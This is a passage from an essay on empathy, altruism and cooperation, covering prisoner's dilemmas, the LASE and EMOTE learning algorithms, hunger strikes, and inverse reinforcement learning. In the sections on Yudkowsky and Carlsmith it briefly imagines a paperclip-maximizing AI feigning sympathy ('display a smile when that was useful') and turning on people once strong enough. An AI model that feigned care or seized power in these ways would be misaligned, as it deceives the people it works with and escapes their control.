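| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | Never |

So a moderately caring player can stand up to a selfish one if she looks ahead, but as her concern grows, she gains less from doing so. At a weight of 0.6, she values Cinque getting 5 points as much as both of them getting 3. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly finds, in a version of Buchanan's model, that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show the courage they need.

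Some economists deny that this is a dilemma. According to *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, once altruism passes a certain threshold, both players are satisfied with the outcome and no alternative would make one better off without harming the other. The same is true of Tanya and Cinque, since he can't get more than 5 points. Dughera et al. (2020), in *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma*, likewise find that one-sided altruism can make both parties better off without making the egoist cooperate. This reply is fair if we count Tanya's pleasure in Cinque's winnings as a benefit to her. But it does not show that they are cooperating, and a Samaritan who gives everything away will eventually run out of resources.

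### Rewarding partners for what they do

One way to avoid exploitation is to make generosity depend on how the partner behaves. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, presented an algorithm for this at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Their agents, called LASE, learn by trial and error and can give part of their reward to others. In each round, an agent does the following for each partner:

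1. It estimates how much future reward it can expect, given what everyone has just done.
2. It guesses what the partner could see, and uses this to forecast how likely the partner was to choose each available action.
3. It works out how much reward it would have expected on average if the partner had chosen according to that forecast, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
4. It subtracts this average from the first estimate and divides the result by the gap between the partner's most and least helpful actions. With several partners, it also divides by their number.
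5. It gives the partner that fraction of its reward, or nothing if the result is negative.

Whatever an agent gives, it loses. It then learns to maximise the reward it has left, plus any gifts it receives.

Suppose Tanya uses this method for a single round, and she and Cinque both cooperate. She gets 3 points, and would have got 0 if he had defected. If she thought there was a 60% chance that he would cooperate, she expected 1.8 points. She got 1.2 more than she expected, and dividing that by 3 gives 0.4, so she gives him 40% of her 3 points. If he had defected, she would have given him nothing.

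In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. The dilemma was mild, with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, so an agent with a fixed concern weight above about 0.14 would also have cooperated. LASE's rule gives less to a partner whose cooperation is more predictable, and nothing to one whose cooperation is certain. According to Kong and colleagues' equations, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma stops short of 100% because the gifts shrink as everyone becomes more reliable, and the temptation to defect returns.

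The other tests included Cleanup, a game in which four agents collect apples that stop growing unless one of them clears waste from a river. In one run that Kong and colleagues describe, a single LASE agent did all the cleaning but collected no apples, and the other three shared their rewards with it. When they put one LASE agent with three partners that followed fixed rules, it gave the most reward to the one that always cleaned, less to the one that acted at random, and the least to the one that only collected apples.

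In the most relevant test, Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to start cleaning, so the LASE agent could collect apples itself. For comparison, they tested an agent that tried to maximise the whole group's reward. That agent did all the cleaning and got nothing, although the group earned about as much in both cases. Conditional giving therefore avoided the Samaritan's problem, at least with partners that could learn from rewards.

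Kong and colleagues describe the process as cognitive empathy. LASE forecasts its partners' behaviour, but it values their actions only by how much they benefit the agent itself. The Partner in Yoshida and Man's simulation was hungry and unable to act, so it would have had nothing to offer a LASE agent and would have received nothing. The algorithm protects against exploitation by rewarding help, and it lacks the concern for others that made Tanya exploitable.

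### Concern that depends on conduct

How much one agent cares about another can also depend on how the other behaves. Suppose Tanya has a weight of 0.5 towards Cinque after he cooperates, but only 0.1 after he defects. She will then want to defect after he does, so her threat to do so is believable. In effect, she plays tit for tat, so a selfish Cinque will cooperate if he is patient enough.

However, if Cinque's concern changes in the same way, they are as vulnerable to accidental defections as two tit-for-tat players. More protection from selfish partners therefore means less patience with partners who defect by accident. Lowering concern only after several defections would be a reasonable compromise.

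Whether people share another person's pain seems to depend on how that person has treated them, at least in men. In a 2006 brain-imaging experiment, Tania Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a game with actors who treated them fairly or unfairly, and then watch the actors receive painful stimulation. Both men and women showed activity in pain-related brain areas when a fair player was in pain. In men, this response was much weaker when the player had been unfair. The experiment did not test whether the response affected how volunteers would play with the same person again.

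Evidence from repeated games is weaker. In *Empathy and Collective Action in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sautter, 2006), an early version of the research in *A dual-edged sword*, 133 students played 15 rounds against a computer they believed was a person. The computer mostly cooperated at first, defected four times in a row, and then cooperated until the end. Students who described themselves as more empathetic cooperated slightly less in response to the run of defections, though the result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They were no more willing than the others to cooperate again afterwards.

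Over the whole game, the most empathetic students fell into two groups of 18, one fairly cooperative and the other fairly uncooperative. The uncooperative group tended to come from larger towns and richer families. Sautter suggests that people in small towns learn to cooperate because they keep meeting each other. But he noticed the two groups on a graph and then tested for them in the same data, which makes the statistical result hard to trust. He had also told students that the winner would get full extra credit and the loser half. This rewarded them for beating their partner, so they may not have been playing a prisoner's dilemma.

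### Emotions as a guarantee

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that caring about others can benefit a person even when she could cheat without being caught. Many worthwhile ventures, such as running a business together, give each partner chances to cheat in secret. A selfish person would take those chances, so others have reason to avoid working with him. Someone whose guilt or sympathy for her partner would stop her from cheating is a safer choice. If others can tell that she is trustworthy, she gets opportunities that the selfish person doesn't, and these may be worth more than what she gives up by staying honest.

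Frank argues that people can recognise a caring person because emotions affect the face, voice and posture in ways that are hard to control. The emotion has to be genuine, because someone who only acted caring for profit would cheat when cheating was more profitable. Frank made a similar argument about anger, which can make a threat believable because an angry person will retaliate even when doing so harms her. On his view, others could safely work with someone who had both emotions, but would risk retaliation if they betrayed her.

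The argument depends on how accurately people can tell who is caring. Suppose half of a population are carers, who care enough to cooperate unconditionally, and the other half are selfish. People meet at random, and if either refuses to play, each gets 1 point. Carers play only with people who seem caring, and their judgement is right with probability *q*. With Tanya and Cinque's payoffs, carers average (1 + *q* + 2*q*²)/2 points and selfish players average 3 − 2*q*. Carers do better only if *q* is above about 77%, or 88% if only one person in ten is caring.

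Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could predict each other's choices in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three, and then each played a single prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the others and predicted what the other player would do. About a quarter of the choices were defections, but predictions of defection were right more than half the time, which was clearly better than guessing. The result doesn't show that people were reading emotions, because some groups could discuss the game and make promises.

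Any sign that earns trust is also worth imitating. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed research on lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those lies had low stakes, and people choosing a business partner can take longer to get to know candidates and ask about their reputations. But if skilled imitators are as hard to spot as ordinary liars, carers in the example above would do worse than selfish players.

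Frank expected honest and dishonest people to coexist. When nearly everyone is trustworthy, checking people carefully isn't worth the effort, so dishonest imitators do well. As imitators become more common, people check more carefully and imitators do worse. The argument is weaker for artificial agents because a program can produce sympathetic words whether or not its objective gives any weight to the listener. Its partner would need other evidence, such as the readable code in Tennenholtz's model.

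Being recognisable also makes carers easier for exploiters to find. Frank's carers do well because they can turn down partners who seem untrustworthy. If Tanya can't choose her partner, and her concern doesn't depend on how he behaves, showing it makes her an easier target.

### Empathy or reciprocity

If Tanya cares about Cinque only while he treats her well, it may seem that her empathy has become reciprocity. Hwang and Bowles give a way to separate the two. In their model of a public goods game, each member values another's payoff at

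*a* + *r* × *b*,

compared with 1 for her own. Here *a* is unconditional altruism, *r* is the strength of her reciprocity, and *b* is the other's standing, which runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to 1 for someone who contributes everything.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5. A member then gives a full contributor's payoff a weight of 0.6 and a non-contributor's payoff a weight of −0.4. The negative weight means that she wants the non-contributor to lose, not just that she cares less about him. This hostility is useful because the threat of punishment leads people to contribute. In this example, a member must contribute 40% of the maximum to avoid punishment, but if *a* rises to 0.3, 20% is enough. Hwang and Bowles show that, over a middle range, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so more altruism leads to lower contributions.

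The formula does not specify why someone cares. A person may treat a cooperative partner well to secure future favours, or because the partner's conduct has made her care about his welfare for its own sake. Batson's definition of empathic concern fits the second case, even though her concern is conditional. A friend who would stop caring about Nadia if she betrayed him can still care about her for her own sake now.

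The two motives lead to different choices in a last round that both players know about in advance. A selfish reciprocator has no reason to cooperate in that round, but Tanya does if Cinque has cooperated until then, because her weight is still 0.5. The motives also differ when a partner can no longer reciprocate. If Cinque has always cooperated and then falls ill, Tanya will help him, whereas a LASE agent would stop giving once his actions no longer affected its reward. By these tests, concern can depend on a partner's conduct and still be empathic.

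The conduct that makes someone withdraw their concern also matters. Tanya withdraws hers because Cinque cheated her, and he can win it back by cooperating. But if the neighbour who opposes fox hunting withdraws her concern because the other neighbour hunts, he would have to give up what he values to regain it.

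## Partners whose ends are alien or opposed

The hunter and his neighbour disagree about foxes, but each knows what grief and embarrassment feel like. Other partners might have much less in common with us. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, imagined that four billion people have a fatal disease. The cure requires a substance that people can produce only by working with a "paperclip maximizer" from another universe, whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its own universe. It can turn the same substance into paperclips. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

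| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Humanity saves another billion people by defecting, whatever the paperclip maximizer does, and the maximizer gets two fewer paperclips. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, as Tanya and Cinque do. Yudkowsky specified that the maximizer feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips, no hurt at losing them and no sense of betrayal. Even someone who cared about its goal would defect unless she valued each paperclip at more than half a billion lives.

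Yudkowsky calls the usual story of the two prisoners "fake" because it asks readers to pretend that the prisoners don't care about each other, which he thinks people can't do. A reader who says she would stay silent may simply prefer a short sentence for both to going free while her partner serves three years. In that case she faces no dilemma, and her choice comes from sympathy, though she may credit it to her reasoning.

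In the comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the numbers in a payoff table should already include any concern for the other player. Yudkowsky replied that telling students this doesn't work, and that they need an example in which the numbers describe what they actually want. Another commenter worked out what such an example would require if each player gave the other's outcome half as much weight as her own. For the table to contain 5, 3, 1 and 0 after counting this concern, a lone defector would have to gain 10 and the victim lose 5. If each player gave both outcomes equal weight, no table could produce the dilemma, because both players would place the same value on any given result.

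Yudkowsky may overestimate how much empathy people feel in ordinary games. In Batson and Ahmad's experiment, almost all participants without induced empathy defected when their partner had defected. But readers who imagine themselves in a cell with an accomplice may feel more empathy than students playing for lottery tickets.

When one reader took the essay as an argument for defecting, Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say I would defect." He thinks even a paperclip maximizer might cooperate with a partner it believes can predict its decision. That would be a way to cooperate without sympathy, like Tennenholtz's programs that read each other's code.

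### Predicting without feeling

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky explains how a mind could understand people without sharing their feelings. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave similarly, and "sympathy" to mean smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. His "sympathy" is affective empathy.

He argues that a brain is too complex for anyone to work out a theory of one from scratch in a lifetime, so people use their own brain as a model of other people's. He suggests that evolution then added shared feeling because a parent who winces when her child winces will help in many situations, without needing a separate urge for each. The same feelings would help people keep allies who return favours. A computer program can instead run a separate model of a mind built quite differently from its own, without letting the modelled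 feelings affect its own goals. A maximizer that still needed people's help could learn what pleases them and display a smile when that was useful.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the claim about what is possible is sound. Foerster and colleagues' learning agents already forecast a partner's behaviour without sharing any feeling. This doesn't mean that artificial agents must lack shared feeling, or something that works like it. For example, Yoshida and Man gave their agents a shared drive by adding one term to an equation.

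According to Yudkowsky, aliens without sympathy might still trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisals. One of his readers argued that a maximizer too weak to overpower people would be as useful a partner as anyone else. Another replied that it would turn on them as soon as it could. Both could be right, since fear of reprisals protects a treaty only while each side can still harm the other.

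### A hunger strike

Human partners do have feelings, but these can be a poor guide to what they value. In November 2014, 45 undocumented migrants in Brussels began a hunger strike to demand residence permits. For *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness* (2022), Vanobberghen, Lafaut and colleagues held group discussions with 18 of the doctors, nurses and medical students who had volunteered to look after the strikers.

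The strikers lived on sweetened drinks for 64 days. Belgian law allowed temporary permits for people with life-threatening illnesses, and earlier hunger strikers had received these permits once they were sick enough. So the strikers' physical decline was part of their method, although they mostly seemed to want to live. One junior doctor found it "very difficult to let people deteriorate". The volunteers recommended vitamin B1 and extra salt, which reduced the risk of lasting damage without ending the strike.

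Suppose a nurse had secretly mixed nutrients into one woman's drinks. The woman would have felt stronger and suffered less, but her hunger strike might have failed without her knowing why. The nurse could have done this even while fully sharing the woman's suffering. To see why it was wrong, the nurse would have to know what the woman was trying to achieve and treat that as a reason to leave the drinks alone.

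A defender of affective empathy could answer that the nurse should also share the woman's determination and foresee her despair if the strike failed. This helps as long as the woman lives to learn the result. But one junior doctor thought that strikers might be willing to die to prove how terrible their situation was. If a striker died and the others then got permits, she would have achieved part of what she wanted but would feel nothing about it.

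The philosopher Stephen Darwall draws the distinction behind this example in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), which argues that what benefits a person differs from what she values or prefers, even when her preferences are rational. Batson's empathic concern is about a person's welfare, whereas the concern weights calculated for Tanya assume that she cares about Cinque's aims. If Cinque were on hunger strike and Tanya cared only about his health, greater concern could make her more likely to defeat him.

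Prison authorities have often ended hunger strikes by force-feeding the strikers. *Forced to Live* mentions British suffragettes, Irish republicans and detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The authorities had reasons besides kindness, but a doctor who wanted only to save a striker's life might have done the same. The World Medical Association regards force-feeding as inhuman, degrading and never justified.

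*Redesigning Prison Healthcare* advises clinicians treating a prisoner on hunger strike to establish whether she can understand and weigh the decision, whether she is acting voluntarily, and whether her wishes persist. They can do this without sharing her feelings or approving of her cause. The Brussels volunteers' task was easier in one respect, because they sympathised with the migrants' demands. A prison doctor who detests a striker's cause has to respect her refusal without that sympathy.

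### Goals without feelings

People seem to give less weight to a partner's earnings when nobody will enjoy them. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) had 899 people choose how to divide money with a partner. Some played a dictator game, and the others a game in which the partner moved first. The partner was either a person or a computer program, and the researchers told different groups different things about where the program's money would go.

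| Who received the partner's money | Share of generous choices |
|---|---|
| The human partner | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person, in the program's place | 24.3% |
| The program's programmer | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

The participants were less than half as generous to a machine that kept its earnings as to a person. They probably understood that a machine can have a goal. In an earlier survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, people tended to agree that machines can be programmed to behave as if they desire money, but not that machines actually need or desire it.

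Some of the remaining generosity may have come from not wanting to waste money. Only 3% to 5% of participants chose the generous option when the machine had no human beneficiary and the choice would not have raised the combined total. The researchers think they were probably confused or wanted to make a good impression on the experimenters.

However, the machine that "kept" its money had no use for it, because the researchers never paid it out. People might give more to a machine that would spend the money on some goal. The results are also more encouraging for artificial agents that act on someone's behalf, since a person benefits when they succeed.

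### Chocolate for liquorice

When people feel for someone, they often start from something similar in their own lives. *EMOTE*, a paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues from the 2024 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, turns this into an algorithm. In their example, a woman who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice won't relate to a man enjoying liquorice if she imagines eating it herself, but she will if she imagines that he is eating chocolate.

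Two agents are *analogous* if, for every feature that one values, the other values some feature to a similar degree. Suppose a learning agent collects red pellets in a small grid world and watches another agent that collects green ones.

1. The learner finds out from its own rewards how valuable each action is in each situation.
2. It observes an action by the other agent. A neural network then redraws the scene, changing as little as possible, so that the learner itself would have chosen that action. If the other agent walks to a green pellet, the network may turn the pellet red.
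3. The learner values the redrawn scene by its own standards and assumes that the other agent values the real scene equally.
4. It works out the reward for each of the other agent's actions by taking the action's value and subtracting the discounted value of the best action available next.

Goals are hard to infer from behaviour because the same action can serve different goals. An agent that walks from A to B may be attracted to B or may want to get away from A. The algorithm chooses between these explanations by assuming that the other agent resembles the learner, but the walk gives no evidence for that assumption. The algorithm also uses the same assumption to estimate how strongly the other agent cares, which makes the two sides' gains look easier to compare than they are.

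The method improves on asking "How would I feel in that position?" An earlier algorithm that Senadeera and colleagues discuss did roughly that, by applying the learner's own values unchanged to the other agent. Their own algorithm allows the two agents' values to differ as long as they correspond. Neither algorithm involves feeling, but a person looking for a feeling to share can make the same substitution.

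To make the learner considerate, the researchers had it count the other agent's estimated rewards as well as its own. In one game, only the learner could open a door that blocked one of the other agent's pellets. The learner opened the door in about 40% of games under the new method, compared with 17% under an earlier method and 9% when it was selfish.

In another game, the other agent's only aim was to harm the learner. The considerate learner harmed this opponent in 10% to 12% of games, compared with 29% for a selfish learner. But it completed its own task in only 44% to 47% of games, compared with 73% for the selfish learner. It had learned restraint towards an opponent that showed none, so it was in much the same position as a caring Tanya with a selfish Cinque.

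Senadeera and colleagues describe two situations in which the mapping fails. In the first, the other agent's goals are more complex or diverse than the learner's, so the learner has too few valued features to represent them. A paperclip maximizer that used this method on people would have to represent friendship, health and music all as paperclips. In the second, the two agents' goals have little or nothing in common, as when one collects objects and the other explores.

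People would also have trouble understanding the maximizer. We could compare its paperclips to our children, since both matter enormously to someone. This might help us predict how hard it would work to protect the paperclips, but we would also wrongly imagine that it would grieve if it lost them.

Even a good mapping can leave out what the two sides disagree about. The neighbour who opposes hunting might understand the hunter's attachment by thinking of the choir she has sung in since childhood, and so feel something of what he would lose if the village banned the hunt. But she opposes the hunt because it kills animals, and the comparison with her choir leaves that out.

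### Caring about the goal

One reply to these difficulties is that a person can care about what an agent is trying to achieve instead of how it feels. A nurse who cares about the striker's goal will not tamper with her drinks. Someone could also help the maximizer because it wants paperclips, even though it will never enjoy them.

Concern for another agent's goals doesn't require affective empathy in principle. It requires knowledge of those goals, which prediction or conversation can supply, and a motive that gives them some weight. Yudkowsky considered such a motive when he asked why evolution hadn't given people an abstract desire for their relatives to get what they want. He answered that shared feeling was easier to evolve, which leaves open the possibility that a designer could build the abstract desire. But the results with machine partners suggest that people's concern for a partner's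 goals is fairly weak when there is nobody to feel for.

Concern for a partner's goals also doesn't change the choice in the true prisoner's dilemma, where nobody should value a paperclip at half a billion lives. It matters more when helping requires little sacrifice. If the paperclip maximizer wanted a tonne of scrap steel that people had no use for, giving its goal even a very small weight would justify handing the steel over.

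When ends are opposed, the problem is that if the neighbour gives the hunter's goal weight for its own sake, she has some reason to want a hunt she thinks cruel to go ahead. The extreme version of this view is preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects it partly because it would have to count sadists' preferences.

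### Respecting boundaries

Carlsmith still thinks that other agents' preferences should have some intrinsic weight. Being nicer than "Clippy", his name for the paperclip maximizer, includes not killing or enslaving agents with different values, and helping them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice. Much of his argument concerns norms about whose business something is.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who are kind, honest and law-abiding, and who spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, as most of us would find somebody's noise music or stamp collection, but we don't think that entitles us to interfere. He calls a wish to control what others do in their own sphere a "meddling preference". A person can resist such a wish without feeling any of the sect's delight in paperclips.

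Carlsmith then supposes the sect grows rich by fair means until most of the universe's resources go towards paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and generous share. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he thinks competing with the sect for unclaimed resources is very different from defending oneself against people who kill and steal, and that becoming an aggressor to stop the waste would be different from both. Someone who thinks only about whose values are better would miss these distinctions.

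Carlsmith is open to extending this restraint to agents that feel nothing. He doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to carry so much moral weight, and notes that aliens could dismiss us in the same way for lacking some mental feature they valued. He adds in a footnote that game theory applies whether or not the other agent is conscious. So respect for boundaries, even more clearly than concern for goals, can operate without affective empathy. Shared feeling may partly explain why people came to value such respect, but someone can also respect a boundary out of principle or habit.

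Restraint of this kind is less useful when the other side shows none. If humanity respected the maximizer's share in the true prisoner's dilemma and the maximizer defected, nobody would be cured. Carlsmith accepts that tolerant societies need force to defend themselves, and that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks people and AI systems may have comparable power for some important period.

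It can also be unclear where the boundaries are. Carlsmith doesn't think privacy protects a parent who abuses a child or a sadist with a torture chamber, and he thinks preventing suffering can justify crossing a border. He notes that when Yudkowsky tried to persuade an interviewer that the interviewer might want to take over an alien society, Yudkowsky described one with wars or something like factory farming. Sympathy for the victims may affect people's judgment of that example without their noticing, much as sympathy for the other prisoner does in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

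The neighbours who disagree about hunting have this problem. The hunter may say that what he does on his own land is his business, but his neighbour thinks the hunt is an exception because it hurts the fox. Telling them to respect each other's boundaries won't help, since they disagree about whether those boundaries cover the hunt. Affective empathy may make cooperation harder, because the more the neighbour feels for the fox, the less willing she will be to leave the hunter alone.

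## Whether understanding another's values requires adopting them

The neighbour who opposes fox hunting has a reason to be wary of understanding the hunter. If she could understand his love of hunting only by coming to share it, trying to get on with him would mean giving up part of her objection to the hunt. Whether she would have to do so depends on what "understanding" involves.

### An atheist and her fasting guest

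Ingrid, an atheist, is hosting her colleague Yusuf during Ramadan, the month when observant Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset.

A woman can *represent* the values of a man who is fasting for religious reasons. She knows that he will refuse coffee at eleven, that he believes God asks him to fast, and that he would mind breaking the fast by accident much more than he minds being thirsty. The owner of the café downstairs knows all this too and orders fewer sandwiches because of it, but he has no desire to fast himself.

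A person can feel the appeal of another's value without adopting it. Suppose a woman who does not fast watches Yusuf, who does, sit with a date in his hand and wait for the last minute of his fast to pass. For a moment, she likes the idea of living a day structured that way. The next afternoon she is hungry, and she fries onions at four o'clock with the kitchen door open, while Yusuf is still fasting.

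Ingrid can *give weight to Yusuf's success* in keeping the fast. She moves dinner to after sunset and sets an alarm so that he doesn't miss the meal before dawn, because the fast matters to him. Many hosts would do this without having felt the fast's appeal. Ingrid still eats lunch, and if Yusuf lost his faith, she would happily make lunch for him too.

Or she can *adopt* the value, in which case she would keep the fast even if Yusuf had never existed.

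On this description, Ingrid could represent the fast without feeling its appeal, feel its appeal without helping Yusuf, and help him without fasting. Someone who thinks understanding requires adoption would object that this description is wrong about the evening with the date, because if the fast really did seem fine to her, she had already begun to value it.

### The argument for adoption

The argument has three premises.

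1. To understand a value is to grasp why its object seems worth pursuing to the person who holds it.
2. Nobody can grasp this without feeling the object's appeal.
3. To feel the appeal of something is already partly to value it.

Together they imply that Ingrid can't understand the fast without partly valuing it. This falls short of full adoption, since she might value the fast a little and never skip a meal. The conclusion would still be unwelcome to the neighbour, who doesn't want to value fox hunting at all.

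### Grasping the point

The café owner does seem to lack what Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, calls humane understanding, the direct apprehension of the intelligibility of another person's emotions. She holds that it comes only from empathy, by which she means emotionally charged imaginative perspective-taking. But she presents it as one form of understanding, which leaves room for others.

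Understanding the point of a person's value also helps predict their behaviour. The café owner's rule, "no food before sunset", will mislead him when Yusuf is ill or travelling, because Islamic law allows Yusuf to postpone the fast then. Someone who knew that Yusuf fasts as an act of worship, and not to test his endurance, would be less surprised to see him eating.

However, Yusuf could explain this to the café owner. The owner would then know why Yusuf thinks the fast is worth keeping, just as a historian can know why medieval pilgrims walked to Santiago, and he might be no more moved than before. So understanding a value plausibly includes knowing the holder's reasons for it. The dispute is over whether a person can know them as reasons without feeling their force.

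### Feeling the pull

The best support for the view that people can't understand another's values without adopting them comes from *simulation theory*, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed from the 1980s onwards. They argue that we understand other people mostly by using our own minds as models. The rival view is that we apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action. In a simulation, to understand Yusuf, Ingrid pretends to believe that God has asked her to fast, lets her own sense of obligation respond, and attributes the resulting decision to Yusuf without acting on it herself.

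Karsten Stueber, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy, regards empathy as central to understanding other people as agents. He accepts that we may recognise anger in a face without re-enacting anything, but argues that we have to think through someone's thoughts ourselves to see them as reasons for what they did. Whether a thought is a good reason depends on so many of the person's other beliefs and desires that no theory could list them all in advance.

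This is a strong argument for re-enacting another person's thinking, but it's less clear that doing so requires feeling. Ingrid can follow Yusuf from "God asks this of me" to "so I won't drink" much as she would follow a proof from an assumption she rejects.

Adam Smith based moral judgement on shared feeling, but he allowed that a person can judge without feeling anything at the time. Someone in a solemn mood can see that a joke deserves the laughter it gets. If we hear that a passing stranger's father has just died, we accept that his grief is fitting, though we may be too busy to feel any of it. Smith thought we can do this because we know from experience what we would feel if we stopped to imagine the situation fully. In the same way, Ingrid might make sense of the fast by remembering promises that were hard for her to keep, even if the fast itself doesn't move her.

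People may also be unable to feel things as somebody else does. Smith wrote that when he condoles with a bereaved father, he imagines changing "persons and characters" with him, not just circumstances. Bailey, in *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*, sets out an objection from the philosopher Peter Goldie. A timid person sees a bouncing puppy as frightening without first reflecting that he is timid. A bold person trying to see it as he does has to keep his timidity in mind and work out what would follow from it. She therefore relates to his character from the outside, which he never does.

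If Goldie is right, the claim that understanding requires feeling is too strong. It would imply that hardly anyone understands a person of a different temperament, even after forty years of marriage to them.

As a solution, Bailey tentatively suggests that each of us may have a "home" sensibility and several others that we slip into as our moods change. An optimist could then draw on her own melancholy to empathise with a gloomy friend. Bailey admits that we may be unable to switch sensibilities at will, and she thinks that very monstrous or very saintly outlooks may be beyond most people's reach. The method therefore looks most promising for friends with different temperaments. It would not help anyone empathise with a paperclip maximizer, because nobody has a similar sensibility to draw on.

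### From appeal to value

Smith offers the most obvious support for the view that feeling the appeal of something is already partly valuing it. "To approve of another man's opinions is to adopt those opinions," he wrote, and he thought the same of feelings. On his account, if I imagine your misfortune and my grief matches yours, I approve of your grief, because my own response is the only standard I have for judging yours.

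But Smith was writing about approval, not understanding. A juror can follow every step of the defence's case and remain unconvinced, and nothing in Smith suggests she has failed to understand it. His account even covers people who share a feeling but disapprove of it. If I feel some of your anger at a late train, but much less than you do, I will think you are overreacting.

A better reason for the premise is that when we feel an emotion, its object seems good or bad to us. Part of being afraid of a dog is that the dog seems dangerous, so part of feeling the appeal of a fast is that fasting seems good. This is probably true, but things can seem different from how we believe they are. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it's straight. A recovering alcoholic may feel the appeal of a drink more strongly than anyone else in the room and wholeheartedly wish he didn't.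 If he partly values drinking, then "partly valuing" means only feeling an attraction, and the argument's conclusion is no longer worrying.

The philosophical puzzle of *imaginative resistance* gives the premise some indirect support. Readers readily imagine talking animals and time travel, but many balk at a story that asks them to accept that killing a baby was right because it was a girl. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that these readers are mostly unwilling, not unable, to imagine this, because they suspect that the author wants them to apply the outlook to the real world. If she is right, people treat imagining that a value is correct as riskier than imagining that dragons exist. The caution may be reasonable, since people's attitudes sometimes shift after they hear an opponent's story.

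Still, being at risk of acquiring a value is different from already having it. Gendler's explanation also implies that unwilling readers could enter into the outlook if they chose, and then leave it behind. Other philosophers think some readers can't, and Gendler later accepted that this is sometimes true. Such an inability would be a bigger problem for the neighbour than the original argument, because she would be safe from coming to love the hunt only by being unable to understand it in this way.

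The argument that understanding another's values requires adopting them fails, mainly because a person can feel drawn to a value without endorsing it. It does give someone who is easily swayed a practical reason for caution.

### Inferring a value without holding it

Computer scientists have a method for learning what another agent values in which feeling plays no part. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and the learner looks for behaviour that earns a high score. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, runs the other way. The learner watches behaviour and looks for a reward function *R* that would make it sensible, so that

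expected total of *R* from the observed behaviour ≥ expected total of *R* from any alternative.

It is too easy to find a scoring function under which a person's observed behaviour does at least as well as any alternative. A function that scores every outcome as zero meets this condition whatever the person does, so a learner trying to infer the person's values needs further assumptions, for example that the observed behaviour should score better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

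Suppose Ingrid's household robot starts by considering that Yusuf may dislike her cooking, be on a diet, or be fasting. At three o'clock he refuses a glass of water, which few dieters would do. Just after sunset he drinks two glasses and eats everything on the table. The robot settles on a function that gives −10 for anything he eats or drinks in daylight and +1 for a meal after dark.

This process does not determine what the robot will do with the function. Its designer could have it serve dinner when Yusuf's score would be highest, which gives weight to his success. A caterer could use the same function to cut waste, and a practical joker could use it to choose when a cake would tempt Yusuf most. The designer could also apply the function to the robot's own conduct, so that it refused to recharge in daylight. The robot adopts Yusuf's value only in this last case. Engineers sometimes want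 this, as when they have a machine learn a skill by inferring an expert's goal, but they must decide separately to build it in.

In *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) propose inverse reinforcement learning as one way for an agent to learn what others want before it looks for a compromise. They contrast their agent with an earlier one by Black and Atkinson, which also models its partner's preferences but uses the model to choose more persuasive arguments. However, how separate modelling another's values is from adopting them depends on the agent's design. Some researchers train AI models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, which would make the two less separate.

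A defender of the argument for adoption can reply that the robot doesn't understand anything, since it has only the number −10 and no idea why Yusuf minds. That may be right. Like the café owner, a robot with only this function couldn't explain why Yusuf ate on a journey. To do better, it would need more information about his reasons, but it wouldn't obviously need to find them attractive.

### Preferring to be someone else

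Harsanyi and Binmore use empathetic preferences to model mathematically how someone can understand another's values without adopting them. In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, Binmore illustrates the idea with Adam and Eve. Adam has a *personal preference* if he would rather wear a fig leaf than eat an apple, whereas someone who would rather be Adam wearing a fig leaf than Eve eating an apple has an *empathetic preference*.

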